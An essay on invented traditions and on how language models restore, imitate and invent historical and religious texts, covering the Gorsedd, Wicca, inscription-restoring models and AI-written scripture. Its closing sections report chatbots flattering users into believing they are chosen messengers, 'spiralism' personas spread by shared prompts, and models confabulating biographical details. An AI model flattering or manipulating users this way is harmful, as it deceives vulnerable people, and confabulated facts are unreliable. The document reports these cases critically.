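| 1874 | Holtzmann suggests that the hare was sacred to Ostara | Weak reconstruction that depends on Grimm's |
| 1883 | Oberle has the goddess turn a bird into a hare | Speculation, marked with "seems" |
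| By 1900 | Newspapers call the story ancient | Invented tradition |
| Since the 1970s | Modern Pagans celebrate Ostara at the spring equinox | Living practice |

Grimm also linked Easter eggs to pagan custom. Patheos' *A Brief History of Ostara* (2016), by a Pagan writer, calls that link largely conjecture and points out that Bede is the only source for either goddess before modern times. The probabilities multiply, as in the argument from silence. If there is an 80% chance that Bede was right, a 50% chance that Germans worshipped the same goddess if he was, and a 10% chance that the hare was hers if they did, the chance that all three are true is 4%.

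Aidan Kelly, an American Pagan, named the modern equinox festival Ostara in the 1970s. People who know this can celebrate it as an open invention, so the festival is not a fraud. It becomes an invented tradition only if someone presents it as an unbroken survival. *The Goddess Eostre*, a scholarly article on Bede's text and modern Pagans, describes a continuum from sceptical scholars to eclectic Pagans who freely reinvent the goddess. Groups such as Asatru, a revival of Norse religion, fall in between and try to reconcile scholarship with faith.

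### How Ithaca and Aeneas restore inscriptions

Scholars who restore inscriptions usually have more evidence than Grimm did. They can often estimate from the stone how many letters are missing, and inscriptions tend to repeat set phrases.

*Restoring and attributing ancient texts using deep neural networks* (Assael, Sommerschield et al., 2022) presents Ithaca, a neural network that Google DeepMind developed with several universities. It was trained on 78,608 Greek inscriptions from the seventh century BCE to the fifth century CE. A historian enters a damaged text and marks the gap. Ithaca processes the text as both characters and words, calculates probabilities for the missing characters and lists the 20 most likely restorations in order. For six missing letters in an Athenian inscription, its first suggestion, *symmachia* ("alliance"), was correct. The next two, the words for an assembly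 and for a treaty between a state and a foreigner, are common in Athenian decrees, so the historian can see which other readings are plausible.

Nobody can check a restoration against a lost original, so the researchers hid between one and ten characters of undamaged text and had Ithaca restore them. Its first suggestion was right 61.8% of the time, and the correct text was among its top 20 suggestions for 78.3% of the gaps. Two specialists were right 25.3% of the time alone and 71.7% of the time with Ithaca's list. They did better together than either the specialists or Ithaca did alone, though two people is a very small sample.

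To give Ithaca more text to learn from, Assael and colleagues kept earlier editors' restorations, marked by square brackets, in the training data. Ithaca therefore learned partly from modern scholars' reconstructions. If its restoration of a missing phrase matches an editor's, that may be because both learned the same editorial habits.

Google DeepMind's *Aeneas transforms how historians connect the past* (2025) describes Aeneas, a successor model for Latin trained on more than 176,000 inscriptions. For gaps of up to ten characters, the correct text was among its top 20 suggestions 73% of the time. This fell to 58% when the length of the gap was unknown. Aeneas also finds real inscriptions with similar wording or origins, so historians can check its suggestions against them.

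Aeneas handles disputed dates in a similar way. Historians disagree about when the *Res Gestae*, the emperor Augustus's account of his own achievements, was written. Aeneas assigned probabilities to a range of dates rather than choosing one, with a small peak around 10 to 1 BCE and a larger one between 10 and 20 CE. The peaks match the two main theories.

Twenty-three historians tried Aeneas, and according to Nature Asia they found its parallels useful in 90% of cases and became 44% more confident in their work. Greater confidence doesn't prove greater accuracy, but Google DeepMind also reports that historians did best when they had both the parallels and the predictions. Aeneas may help less with unusual texts. In Language Log's *AI for reconstructing degraded Latin text*, the Latin scholar Anne Rogerson says it works best where many similar inscriptions survive, though she adds that most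 inscriptions are quite formulaic. Another commentator, Colavito, quoted by Whalen in The Debrief, considers it a useful starting point but notes that its makers do not promise definitive results.

Ithaca works much like a chatbot, using the surrounding text to predict what is missing, and its first choice was wrong in 38% of the tests. The main difference is in how people use the output. A historian using Ithaca knows where the gap is, sees the alternatives with their probabilities, and prints the chosen restoration in square brackets. Someone who asks a chatbot for a druid's prayer may get one fluent text with no brackets and never learn that there was a gap. No one can measure how often a chatbot restores such prayers correctly, because no intact one survives to test it on.

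### Critical fabulation

Some gaps exist because the people who kept the records had no interest in the people they described. "Venus in Two Acts", a 2008 essay by the American scholar Saidiya Hartman, is about one such gap. Venus was a girl who died on a slave ship. In 1792, a London court tried the captain for murdering her and another girl, and acquitted him. Her name appears in the case, but the records contain almost nothing else about her. Hartman was tempted to write a scene in which the two girls comforted each other, but she worried that it would go beyond what the archive allowed.

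She called her approach "critical fabulation". The writer studies the surviving records closely, describes what might have happened, and keeps the limits of the evidence in view. Sui, Duede and colleagues (2025) stress in *Critical Confabulation* that the approach neither turns speculation into fact nor permits writers to invent new historical realities. It resembles reconstruction in using attested sources and a stated method, and in marking inferences with conditional verbs. But a reconstruction is a claim about what probably happened, whereas a critical fabulation may describe only what could have happened.

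A historian might object that no evidence supports one imagined scene over another. That is true, but Hartman answers that a history confined to documented facts lets the slave traders control who is remembered. The two sides can agree about every document and still disagree about whether a history should include an imagined scene. Whichever side is right, readers need to know which parts are imagined.

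Sui and colleagues tested whether language models could help with this kind of work, using a collection of 20,686 documents of Black writing and thought, much of it never widely distributed. To make sure that at least some models had not memorised the answers, they chose OLMo-2, a family of models whose training data is public, and removed every document that overlapped substantially with that data. They picked 156 little-known people who appeared in at least three of the remaining documents. OpenAI's o3 model turned the documents about each person into a dated list of events, with a median of six events per list. Three experts checked 30 of these lists and judged 98.3% of the event summaries correct, although a third of the lists left out some of the person's most important events.

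The researchers then hid one event at a time and asked each model to supply it from the others. A program compared the answer with the real event and counted it as correct if the two were similar enough, with the cut-off set to match a history undergraduate's judgments. Most models, all more than a year old now, scored below 50%. GPT-5-chat scored highest, with 51.0% under the basic instructions and 59.7% when also given the type of event and a prompt meant to encourage creative discussion.

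Models were best at guessing people's roles, such as a job or an office, averaging 44.8%, and worst at guessing changes in thoughts and opinions, at 24.9%. This is discouraging for critical fabulation, since the inner lives of people like Venus are what the records most often lack. Every person in the test also had several documented events, far more than survive for her. And similarity is a looser standard than truth, because an answer can follow the right storyline and still get a name or place wrong.

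Even at a pass rate of 59.7%, two in five answers failed the test. The researchers could identify the failures by looking up the hidden event. Nobody can do that when the gap in the record is real, so readers depend entirely on the text to mark what is inferred. Sui and colleagues want models to offer several possibilities, much as Ithaca does, instead of a single account, and they list tracking the provenance of each detail as future work. That would help, but people copying the text would also have to keep the marks, and Oberle's "seems" was missing from one retelling within six years.

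Finn and Khosrowi's *AI assistants in the archive and the lure of ‘instant history’* examines existing chatbots that answer questions from digitised collections and cite the documents. The European Parliament's archive invited people "to chat directly with the Archive’s documents". Finn and Khosrowi object that the answer is usually an interpretation that depends on which records survived, which were digitised and how the user phrased the question. References help readers check the answer, but they do not show which sentences come from the documents and which the model inferred.

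### Imitating the writing of the past

People also ask models to represent a whole period, for example by answering as a Victorian clergyman would. Because nobody in that period wrote the resulting text, it can be evidence about the Victorians only if the model reliably reproduces how they wrote and thought.

The models available in 2025 were poor at imitating the prose of the past from examples alone. In *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025) asked GPT-4o to continue passages from books of 1905–1914 in the same style. A program trained to date prose mostly placed the results in the twenty-first century, and twenty examples worked no better than one. They then fine-tuned (further trained) the smaller GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand passages from the period, which was enough to fool the dating program.

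Fine-tuning did not reliably fool people in a harder test. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on passages about subjects that people now understand differently, such as beriberi, which doctors once often blamed on a fungus. Expert readers saw four answers to a question and tried to pick the one from a real period source. They picked the real one 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and answers from two models without fine-tuning the remaining 14% of the time. Although the readers were wrong nearly half the time, they did much better than the 25% expected from guessing.

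Readers can also be too suspicious. In *TimeCapsule*, Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) trained a small model only on texts from 1800 to 1875. Two humanities scholars who took part in a test each mistook about 40% of the genuine Victorian excerpts for machine output. A test of two people can't settle much, but the result is a reason to be wary of judging a text by whether it sounds authentic.

When asked about a computer, TimeCapsule called it a "hypertrophied lung". Grigorian and Yaghoobian treat such answers as clues to how Victorian writers connected ideas. They may be right, but no Victorian is known to have made this comparison, so a historian would have to find the connection in real texts before relying on it.

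Newer models are much better. In *Chronologic* (2026), Underwood, Qiu and colleagues gave models 866 questions based on 187 English-language texts from 1831 to 1930. Most questions specify a point of view as well as a date. For one question, the model must say how important the British politician Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India, answering as the Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu would have in 1922. Basu credited Indians with introducing it. One of the wrong answers used for comparison comes from an 1882 colonial government report that credits Macaulay.

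The models wrote their own answers, and a Claude model compared these with the genuine passages. On the hardest questions it also compared them with several wrong answers, and the researchers set the scale so that genuine passages would average 90 out of 100. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.1 on knowledge and inference and 93.0 on filling in missing text. It scored 71.4 on writing new passages to fit a given context, just behind GPT-5.6 at 71.7. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 26.0.

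These models can now closely imitate the style of a particular decade. The dating program's estimates for GPT-6 Astra's answers were off by only about four years on average. But a second program, trained to tell genuine historical prose from a model's imitation, gave the answers just 23.7 out of 100 for authenticity. Underwood and colleagues found that models overuse whatever now seems old-fashioned. Characters in their nineteenth-century novels say "thee" and "thou" where they shouldn't, and women become exaggeratedly pious. A user who expects Victorians to talk like that may find the imitation more convincing than genuine Victorian prose.

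When reasoning models had to choose between one of their own weak answers and the genuine passage, they picked the genuine one 71% to 84% of the time. This ability could help historians working on the nineteenth century, who have plenty of real passages for comparison, but it can't help reconstruct the hymns that Eostre's worshippers may have sung, because none survives to compare with the model's version.

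## New practices that claim to be old

A series of careless retellings gave the Easter hare its supposed pagan origin. For some rituals, a founder invented a false history, and people may keep performing them long after historians have shown that it is false.

### What counts as an invented tradition

In the introduction to Hobsbawm and Ranger's *The Invention of Tradition* (1983), Hobsbawm defines an invented tradition as a set of ritual or symbolic practices that follow accepted rules and teach values through repetition. This repetition implies continuity with the past, and where possible the inventors choose a past that suits them. Hobsbawm calls this continuity "largely factitious", or manufactured.

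His definition does not require anyone to lie. It covers the rituals of English football's Cup Final, which nobody in particular designed, and the British monarch's Christmas broadcast, which openly dates from 1932. A narrower sense of the term covers only practices presented as old, so it excludes the broadcast. The narrower sense is more useful for judging answers about history because it always involves a checkable claim about age.

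Hobsbawm distinguishes tradition from custom, the precedents that guide everyday life in traditional societies. A tradition, old or invented, stays fixed, whereas custom can change as long as each change looks compatible with precedent. In an English court, custom is what the judges do, and tradition is their wigs and robes. People can make false claims about custom too. When a village claimed common land "by custom from time immemorial", the claim often reflected its current strength against the local lord rather than a historical fact.

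Forgery, fakelore and gradual change can all look like invented tradition. The American folklorist Richard Dorson coined "fakelore" in 1950 for made-up stories that writers and advertisers passed off as folktales. Writers of fakelore don't always mean to mislead. Dziak (2023) points out in *Fakelore (pseudo-folklore)* that a children's author who writes a new tale to foster respect for an ethnic group still adds to fakelore if the book doesn't say the tale is invented.

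| Term | What is false | Does it require deceit? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented tradition | The age of a practice | No | A modern church supper billed as the meal Jesus ate |
| Forgery | The author or date of a text or object | Yes | The poems of Ossian, which James Macpherson largely wrote in the 1760s and attributed to an ancient Gaelic bard |
| Fakelore | The folk origin of a story | No | Pecos Bill, a cowboy hero whom a magazine writer created in 1923 |
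| Gradual change | Nothing, unless someone denies the change | No | The founder of Gonja, whose seven sons became five |

An item can also move from one row to another. Jon Olson, an anthropologist, grew up hearing stories about the giant lumberjack Paul Bunyan that had started as advertisements for a lumber company. The people around him passed these stories on by word of mouth, so what Dorson called fakelore had become folklore.

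The historian Peter Burke objected to Hobsbawm's scheme on the grounds that all traditions change, which makes it hard to say where healthy adaptation ends and invention begins. He is right that there is no sharp line, but the claim that a ceremony is a thousand years old is still either true or false.

### Iolo Morganwg and the Gorsedd

Edward Williams (1747–1826) was a stonemason from Glamorgan, in south Wales, who wrote under the name Iolo Morganwg. He invented a druidic ceremony and forged texts that made it look old. He was also a serious scholar. According to the University of Wales's *The Antiquary and Architect of a Nation*, he understood the history of Welsh strict-metre poetry better than any of his contemporaries. He noticed that a statute on the bards attributed to Gruffudd ap Cynan, a medieval ruler, did not date from Gruffudd's time.

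This knowledge made his forgeries hard to detect. He wrote poems in the style of Dafydd ap Gwilym, the fourteenth-century Welsh poet, and got some into the 1789 edition of Dafydd's work. More forgeries appeared in *The Myvyrian Archaiology of Wales*, a collection of early Welsh literature he helped edit. According to People's Collection Wales, he had told his fellow editors that these forgeries were copies of old manuscripts.

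Iolo Morganwg held the first Gorsedd of the Bards of the Isle of Britain on Primrose Hill in London on 21 June 1792. People's Collection Wales' *Iolo Morganwg 1747-1826* describes a small circle of stones with a larger stone in the centre, and green, blue and white ribbons that he tied on the new members' arms. When he held another Gorsedd in September, the ceremonies were only three months old, but the *Morning Chronicle* reported that the bards had met "according to ancient usage" and had observed "the wonted ceremonies".

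Museum Wales' *'Our own pageantry and peacockry'* mentions among his motives English contempt for Welsh culture, jealousy of scholars who thought that the purest Welsh tradition came from Gwynedd in the north, and a wish for a central role in Welsh history. He maintained that druidic lore had survived only in Glamorgan, which would have made him its heir. He also invented an alphabet for the druids, because writers such as Samuel Johnson had linked the supposed barbarity of Celtic peoples to a lack of writing.

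Museum Wales adds that Iolo was addicted to laudanum, a form of opium, which probably affected his view of the world. He may therefore have half believed some of what he invented, but he must have known that he was composing the poems and not copying them.

In 1819, Iolo attached his ceremony to a much older institution, the eisteddfod, a competition for poets and musicians. Earlier eisteddfodau are well documented at Carmarthen in about 1453 and at Caerwys in 1523 and 1567. At a new eisteddfod in Carmarthen, Iolo tied a blue armband on the winner of the main poetry prize. The next morning he held a Gorsedd in the hotel grounds, inside a circle of stones he had brought in his pocket, according to Museum Wales' *Eisteddfod and Gorsedd join forces*. The National Eisteddfod of Wales grew out of such events, so it now combines a ceremony from 1792 with competitions that have medieval precedents.

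Some contemporaries doubted the alphabet, and in 1893 the archaeologist J. Romilly Allen called it "a gigantic fraud". It took until 1926 for the Welsh scholar Griffith John Williams to show that Iolo had written the suspect poems in the 1789 edition.

The Gorsedd survived all this. Its leaders no longer trace it to the ancient druids, as Museum Wales notes, but it still has an Archdruid, and its members still meet in a stone circle. Halliday's *Tudur Dylan confirmed as next archdruid* (2026) reports that members elected the poet Tudur Dylan as Archdruid for 2027 to 2030. Halliday's *Mari Grug, Joe Allen and Aleighcia Scott among new Gorsedd inductees* (2026) reports that the current Archdruid admitted a television presenter, an international footballer and a reggae singer the next day. New members now wear blue or green robes, which were not used in 1792.

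### Wicca and the witch-cult theory

Gerald Gardner, a retired colonial civil servant, announced in 1951 that a pagan witch religion had survived secretly in England. He said one of its last covens had initiated him in the New Forest in 1939. His religion, which became known as Wicca, spread through Britain in the 1950s and reached North America in the 1960s.

Gardner's story matched what many experts already believed. *Modern Pagan Witchcraft* (Hutton, 2025) traces the idea of a surviving witch religion to nineteenth-century academics. Conservative German scholars proposed that the people tried as witches in earlier centuries had belonged to a bloodthirsty pagan cult and had deserved to die. French and American liberals agreed that the cult had existed but described it as a good one that honoured women, nature and freedom. By the middle of the twentieth century, British textbooks presented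 the theory as fact, so a person who checked Gardner's story in a library in 1951 would have found support for it.

The theory collapsed in the 1970s, when historians began to study the trial records systematically and found that the accused had not been practising a surviving pagan religion. Norman Cohn also accused Margaret Murray, the theory's best-known British advocate, of tampering with her sources to fit it. Hutton had believed in the cult. He said in Necropolis Now's *Interview with Professor Ronald Hutton* (2011) that he debated Cohn at Cambridge in 1973 and lost badly.

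This left the New Forest coven, whose existence Hutton says nobody has confirmed. The lack of confirmation proves little, because a secret group would leave few records, and Philip Heselton, a researcher sympathetic to Gardner, has identified people who might have belonged to it. But even if a group of occultists did exist in 1939, that would not show that their religion went back to the Middle Ages, let alone to pagan times.

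The rituals are better evidence. Hutton finds every sign that Gardner assembled the early rituals from existing sources. Doreen Valiente, whom Gardner initiated in 1953, recognised passages by the occultist Aleister Crowley in them and rewrote much of the text. Aidan Kelly, a Pagan himself, went further and argued that modern Witchcraft was largely Gardner's creation. According to Frew, one of Kelly's critics, Kelly's main source was a 275-page manuscript called "Ye Bok of ye Art Magical". Hutton concludes that Gardner and his friends most likely developed the religion together.

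Hutton identifies four links between ancient and modern paganism: ritual magic, the craft of "cunning folk" who sold helpful spells, folk rites, and the long European love of Greek and Roman art and literature. The people who preserved them were Christians, at least in name. Wicca combined them with the worship of pagan deities and added features of its own, such as a divine couple in which the goddess matters more than the god.

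According to Hutton, British Pagan leaders had mostly stopped believing the old story by 1990, nine years before he published his history of Wicca, *The Triumph of the Moon*. At a London conference in 1990, several of them said that Pagans should treat the story as myth and metaphor. Some who had worked with Gardner had always had doubts.

Hutton was close to many of these people, and his account concerns leaders rather than ordinary members. There was more resistance elsewhere, and his *Revisionism and Counter-Revisionism in Pagan History* describes heated arguments among Pagans, especially in North America and Australia. His *Witches, Pagans and Historians* (2016) reviews the first book of a planned sixteen-volume history by Max Dashu that defends much of the older view. Nobody seems to have counted how many practitioners take each side. Llewellyn's *Historians vs. History*, from a publisher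 of occult books, suggests that the vast majority don't care and just continue practising.

### Does an invented origin make a practice inauthentic?

Critics of the Gorsedd or Wicca often move from a date to a verdict. Set out in full, their argument runs:

1. The practice is recent.
2. Its practitioners present it as old.
3. A practice is authentic only if it is as old as its practitioners say.
4. Therefore the practice is inauthentic.

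Ordinary historical evidence can show whether a practice is recent, but its parts may differ in age. The National Eisteddfod's stone circle dates from the 1790s, but its poetry contests have medieval precedents. Wicca is a twentieth-century religion that includes some much older materials. Giving either a single date would be misleading.

Practitioners of a new tradition don't all present it as old, and what they say can change over time. Iolo Morganwg presented the Gorsedd as ancient in 1792, but its leaders today do not. Many Wiccans accept that Wicca is modern, while others say it is old, so an argument that assumes all Wiccans claim an ancient origin is wrong about many of them.

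The claim that authenticity depends on a correct date is strongest when people value a practice for its age. The Encyclopedia of Romantic Nationalism in Europe describes a man who felt a religious thrill at the Gorsedd, largely because he mistakenly believed that its rites went back to the bards of the sixth century. Someone who joined Wicca in 1955 to preserve an ancient religion could also fairly complain that they had been misled.

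But under this principle, if the Gorsedd held the same ceremony two years in a row, with the same words and people, it would become authentic in the second year merely because the Archdruid had stopped calling it ancient. It seems more accurate to say that the ceremony was genuine both times and that the Archdruid's claim about its age in the first year was false.

"Authentic" also has several meanings. A historian may use it to mean "from the period it claims to come from", a practitioner "sincerely performed by people entitled to perform it", and a believer "truly connected with the divine". Evidence about 1792 or 1951 settles authenticity only in the historian's sense. Hutton accepts this division. He argues that "witch" originally meant someone who used magic to do harm, but he also thinks that time and wide usage have legitimised its modern senses, including its use for a member of a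 Pagan religion.

### The Making of the Maori

Calling a tradition an "invention" can have more serious consequences for Indigenous peoples than for Druids and witches, because Indigenous land claims can depend on a people's history. A dispute among anthropologists showed this after Allan Hanson published "The Making of the Maori" in 1989.

Hanson argued that scholars increasingly saw "traditional culture" as something people construct for present purposes, often with anthropologists' help. He analysed two such constructions in New Zealand. In the first, around 1900, European scholars sought to link the Māori to great migrations and to show that their religion was sophisticated. The surveyor S. Percy Smith combined separate tribal accounts into the story of a single Great Fleet that arrived from eastern Polynesia in about 1350. Scholars also promoted Io, a supreme god whose creation of the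 world closely resembles the account in Genesis. Māori leaders had a large part in the second, more recent construction, which presented Māori culture as more spiritual and closer to nature than that of white New Zealanders.

Hanson wanted to explain how ideas like the Great Fleet and Io become authentic, and he pointed out that Māori elders now taught both to younger people as part of their own heritage. He did not conclude that such ideas were fake, but newspapers reported that anthropologists had made up Māori lore, and many Māori were angry. Postcolonial Web's *Go, return on your canoes* explains that the migration story mattered so much because Māori tribes group themselves by the canoe that brought their founding ancestor.

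Jocelyn Linnekin, who had studied the construction of tradition in Hawaii, replied in *American Anthropologist* in 1991. She agreed that people everywhere shape culture in the present, but she worried that most readers take "invention" to mean fabrication, so scholars who use the word may unintentionally weaken Indigenous people's authority over their own culture.

The US Navy had already cited Linnekin's own work to dispute the sacredness of Kahoʻolawe, an island the Navy used for bombing practice, according to the Hawaiian scholar Haunani-Kay Trask. Courts can also demand proof of continuity. In 2002 the High Court of Australia rejected a land claim by the Yorta Yorta people because the trial judge had found that their ancestors had stopped observing their traditional laws and customs in the nineteenth century.

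The anthropologist Marshall Sahlins complained that when European scholars revived a half-imagined antiquity in the fifteenth century, historians called it the Renaissance, but when other peoples do something similar, it is treated as evidence of decline.

This shows why the claim about the Great Fleet has to be narrow, but it doesn't refute Hanson's evidence, and a historian should not suppress a date because someone may misuse it. There is good evidence that Smith assembled the single fleet from separate accounts. That doesn't mean Māori invented their canoe traditions, which are older than Smith's synthesis, or their descent from Polynesian voyagers, which archaeology and language confirm. The origin of Io is still contested. Te Rangi Hiroa, a Māori anthropologist, suspected Christian influence, while others believe Io belonged to an old and secret teaching.

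Ranger also came to dislike the word "invention". In 1983 he had argued that colonial officials in Africa turned flexible customs into rigid law and fixed tribal identities. Ten years later he wrote that "invention" made this sound like a single act by Europeans, when the process had taken decades and Africans had argued over it and reshaped the results. He preferred "imagining", adapted from Benedict Anderson's work on nations as imagined communities. The new term is fairer about who was involved, but it doesn't change how old the customs are.

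### When a practice began and whether people practise it

In all three cases, people argued about age and authenticity together, although the evidence for each was different. Dated texts, objects and eyewitness reports help to show when a practice began. Researchers can find out whether people really practise it by watching them, asking them or looking for membership records and news reports. The election of an Archdruid in 2026 is strong evidence that the Gorsedd exists, but not that it is ancient. Pliny's account of the mistletoe rite, written nearly two thousand years ago, does not show that anyone has kept the rite going since.

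A language model therefore has to answer "when did this begin?" and "is this really practised?" separately. It can answer both in one sentence by saying that Iolo Morganwg invented the Gorsedd ceremony in 1792 and that the Gorsedd's members still perform it at the National Eisteddfod. It would get the date wrong if it called the ceremony an ancient druidic rite. The word "hoax" would be right about Iolo's claims but would mislead anyone asking about the present institution.

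A model can get the status of a tradition right and still confabulate the details. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes an encyclopedia of about a million articles that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote from memory. Its article on Edward Williams (Iolo Morganwg) correctly identifies Iolo as a forger who fabricated druidic texts. But it also describes him as a carpenter's son who was apprenticed in the book trade and died at a place called Ynysgrug. Williams (1959), in the *Dictionary of Welsh Biography*, records that Iolo was a stonemason like his father and died in Trefflemin, his home village. The encyclopedia's article on the Gorsedd gives the right founder and year, but lists Edward Lhuyd among the people the Gorsedd influenced, although he died in 1709, before it was founded.

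These errors also differ from Iolo's because no motive lies behind them. Iolo's inventions often favoured Glamorgan or himself, so asking what he stood to gain helps to identify them. Nobody gains anything from turning a stonemason into a carpenter. A model's inventions tend towards whatever is plausible, so a reader cannot spot them by looking for someone's interests. The user may have a motive, though. Someone who hopes that a family custom is Celtic may phrase the question so that the model supplies a Celtic origin.

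A model also has no community. Iolo and Gardner needed other people to join in, and those people could later question them, as Gardner's initiates did. A chatbot can describe a rite to one person with nobody else there to object. The rite is only text until a group performs it. The same is true of the religions that models openly compose as new work.

If a group did adopt such a rite as ancient, historians would find it harder to trace than the Gorsedd. Iolo's son bound his father's papers into volumes, now in the National Library of Wales, and scholars can compare the forgeries with Iolo's other writings. A chatbot's user may delete the conversation, and asking the same question again may produce a different rite. The AI company may have a log, but a historian would first have to know that a chatbot was involved.

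## Scripture and ritual that models compose as new work

A new prayer that a model writes on request is openly invented, like the stanza in the style of pagan Uppsala, but only as long as its readers know where it came from.

### Sincere, performative and framework speech

A sincere assertion is a claim that the speaker offers as true. In performative speech, such as fiction, a draft or role-play, the speaker does not offer the words as true, because everyone involved knows that it is a performance. People also answer questions within a framework that both parties understand. Someone who asks what the Death card means in tarot wants to know how tarot readers interpret it, so a person who thinks the cards predict nothing can still answer correctly.

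| Kind of speech | Example | What would make it wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere assertion | The oldest surviving tarot cards come from fifteenth-century Italy | An older set of cards |
| Answer within a framework | The Death card means that one thing is ending and another beginning | Tarot readers interpret it differently |
| Performative speech | A fortune-teller in a short story turns over the Death card and screams | No fact could, though the story may be bad |

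A conversation can easily move from composing new work to making claims about history. Suppose the user next asks who invented tarot, and the model replies that Egyptian priests did. That is a sincere claim, and it is false. The French writer Antoine Court de Gébelin published the Egyptian theory in 1781, more than three hundred years after people began playing games with the cards. Some tarot books still repeat the theory, so a model could correctly report it as a belief that some tarot readers hold.

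AI companies publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Anthropic released a new constitution for Claude in January 2026 and uses it in training. In the announcement, Anthropic lists honesty as part of being "broadly ethical" and says it prefers to give Claude reasons rather than rules, reserving fixed rules for some high-stakes cases.

OpenAI's equivalent, the October 2025 Model Spec, instructs models not to mislead users, either by making false statements or by leaving out something that would materially change what the user understands (OpenAI, 2025). But if a user is writing satire and wants made-up government statistics, the model should supply them, because the user has no "reasonable expectation of truth". The same exemption covers creative writing and role-play.

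Another rule in the Spec that affects framework answers is that a model describing a less mainstream religious or cultural tradition should give context and represent the group respectfully. It may explain that no factual evidence supports a practice, but it should not condemn the practice wholesale. ChatGPT can therefore simply explain the Death card, and answer differently if the user asks whether the cards work.

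Both companies admit that their models don't always behave as intended. OpenAI calls the Spec partly "a target", and Anthropic warns of a gap between intention and reality. The rules also change, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list an August 2026 update clarifying how models should handle false or unsupported premises. That would cover a request for an ancient text that does not exist.

The test of reasonable expectation works well for satire, where the user has stated the purpose. It is harder to apply to religion, because a person may ask for a new scripture, know that a machine is writing it, and still hope to find something true in it.

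### The Xeno Sutra

A Buddhist sutra is a text said to contain the Buddha's teaching. *The Xeno Sutra* (Shanahan, Das and Thurman, 2025) analyses a sutra that ChatGPT wrote in April 2025. Murray Shanahan is an AI researcher at Imperial College London who also works part-time for Google, and Robert Thurman is a scholar of Tibetan Buddhism.

OpenAI's o3 model wrote the text at the end of a long conversation with Shanahan. It began with cosmopsychism, the view that the universe as a whole is conscious, and moved on to whether a machine might be conscious too. Shanahan then invited the model to play "the being it wants to become" and had this character meet Maitreya, the future Buddha, in a golden paradise. He asked it to recite Maitreya's message to humanity, which was to be so strange and beautiful that nobody alive could fully understand it. The model produced four versions, and the researchers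 kept the one they found most striking.

Its twelve verses mix Buddhist terms with physics and computing. Emptiness speaks in four notes, *ka la ré Ōm*, each containing the others "curled tighter than Planck", a reference to the smallest lengths in physics. A later verse describes a library in which every book is the first half of the reader's autobiography.

Shanahan and colleagues read the four notes as a creation story. *Ka* is a fracture that divides self from other. *La* is a mirror in which thought turns on itself, bringing suffering but also making study and meditation possible. *Ré* is lightning, the moment of the Buddha's awakening, and *Ōm* is the silence afterwards. The researchers connect the poem's paradoxes with Nāgārjuna, the Indian philosopher who argued that nothing exists independently of other things. They also find a coded account of machine learning in the poem. In this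 reading, the instruction to "choose none, read all" of the library's books represents a model training on its whole collection of text, and the new author who walks away at the end is the trained model.

The researchers describe the poem as fiction from a role-play and don't claim that it is a sutra in any traditional sense, but they do claim that it can still have meaning and value for a Buddhist. They point out that scholars and practitioners widely accept that many sutras were composed after the Buddha's time. Tibetan Buddhists also recognise *termas*, hidden teachings that special individuals discover or receive much later. To check the poem's originality, the researchers searched the internet for 27 unusual phrases from it and found no match for 21.

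A critic could attribute any meaning to Shanahan's prompts, the human writing in the training text, or the people interpreting the poem. Shanahan and colleagues reply that they claim only that readers can find meaning in the text, whatever its source.

This makes their conclusion easy to defend but fairly modest. Three learned readers who pick the best of four poems and study it closely will probably find meaning in it. They did not try the obvious comparison of giving Buddhists this poem and several human ones without saying which was which. The machine-learning themes are also less surprising because the prompts cast the speaker as an AI. And a Buddhist could agree with the whole analysis but hold that a real teaching has to come from an awakened being. Tibetans accept some new scripture, but they have long argued over which discoverers of *termas* were genuine.

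The researchers warn about how people use such texts. Anyone can generate four hundred sutras by pressing a button, so they recommend choosing one and studying it properly. They compare AI used in this way to a "potent, mind-altering drug". Chatbots tend to please their users, so a chatbot may tell someone who wants to be the chosen messenger of a godlike being that they are. The researchers advise regular "reality checks" with family, friends or human teachers.

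The paper labels the poem very clearly, even printing it in purple, but the label would be easy to lose. The first verse begins with "Thus have I heard", the traditional opening of a sutra. The word "Planck" shows that verse 3 is modern, but verse 7 contains no modern terms. The model also wrote commentaries in the voices of Huang Po and Lin-chi, two real ninth-century Zen masters. In one, Huang Po calls a mantra "an empty boat". The line is fiction in the transcript, but it would be a fabricated quotation on a poster with his name underneath.

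### Crustafarianism

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by itself. The agents were meant to do all the posting while people watched. Within days, some agents were promoting a religion called Crustafarianism, which had its own website, scripture and prophets. The crustacean theme came from the lobster mascot of OpenClaw, the software that ran most of the agents.

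The texts based their doctrine on the circumstances of an AI agent. They taught that memory is sacred, so agents should record everything; that the shell is mutable, meaning change is good; and that the congregation is the cache, meaning agents should learn in public. One verse describes waking in each session without memory and being only what one has written down, which reasonably describes a language model that keeps nothing between conversations unless other software stores it. Like the Xeno Sutra, Crustafarianism was an open invention that nobody presented as old.

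It is harder to say how much of it people wrote. The owner of the agent that reportedly founded the religion said the agent did so overnight, while the owner slept. That may be true, but owners could tell their agents what to post, or give them a personality that made religious talk likely. Researchers at the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 people were behind Moltbook's 1.5 million registered agents, and that the site could not check whether an account belonged to an AI.

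In *The Moltbook Illusion* (2026), Ning Li looked for signs that humans were involved in the agents' posts. OpenClaw agents check in at regular intervals, so irregular posting suggests that a person is prompting them. None of the viral episodes that Li traced clearly began with an agent acting alone. Timing is indirect evidence and can't show who chose the words. To establish that, a historian would need the owner's instructions and the agent's logs.

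### Spiralism

In spiralism, many users took a chatbot's inventions as revelation. Adele Lopez, a software engineer, described the pattern in "The Rise of Parasitic AI", a September 2025 post on the forum LessWrong. From the spring of that year, people had been reporting that their chatbot, usually ChatGPT running GPT-4o, had awakened and taken on a personality of its own. The personas' messages were about spirals, recursion and mysterious glyphs. Users posted manifestos online, along with prompts meant to awaken the same persona in other people's chatbots.

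Lopez thought heavy drug use, mental illness and an existing interest in mysticism made people more susceptible. Her evidence was mostly what users chose to post publicly, so it shows that the pattern existed but not how common it was. Reporters found similar cases by talking to families. Miles Klee's 2025 article for Rolling Stone, which Shanahan and colleagues cite in their cautions, describes a mechanic in Idaho whom ChatGPT had named the "spark bearer" for bringing it to life.

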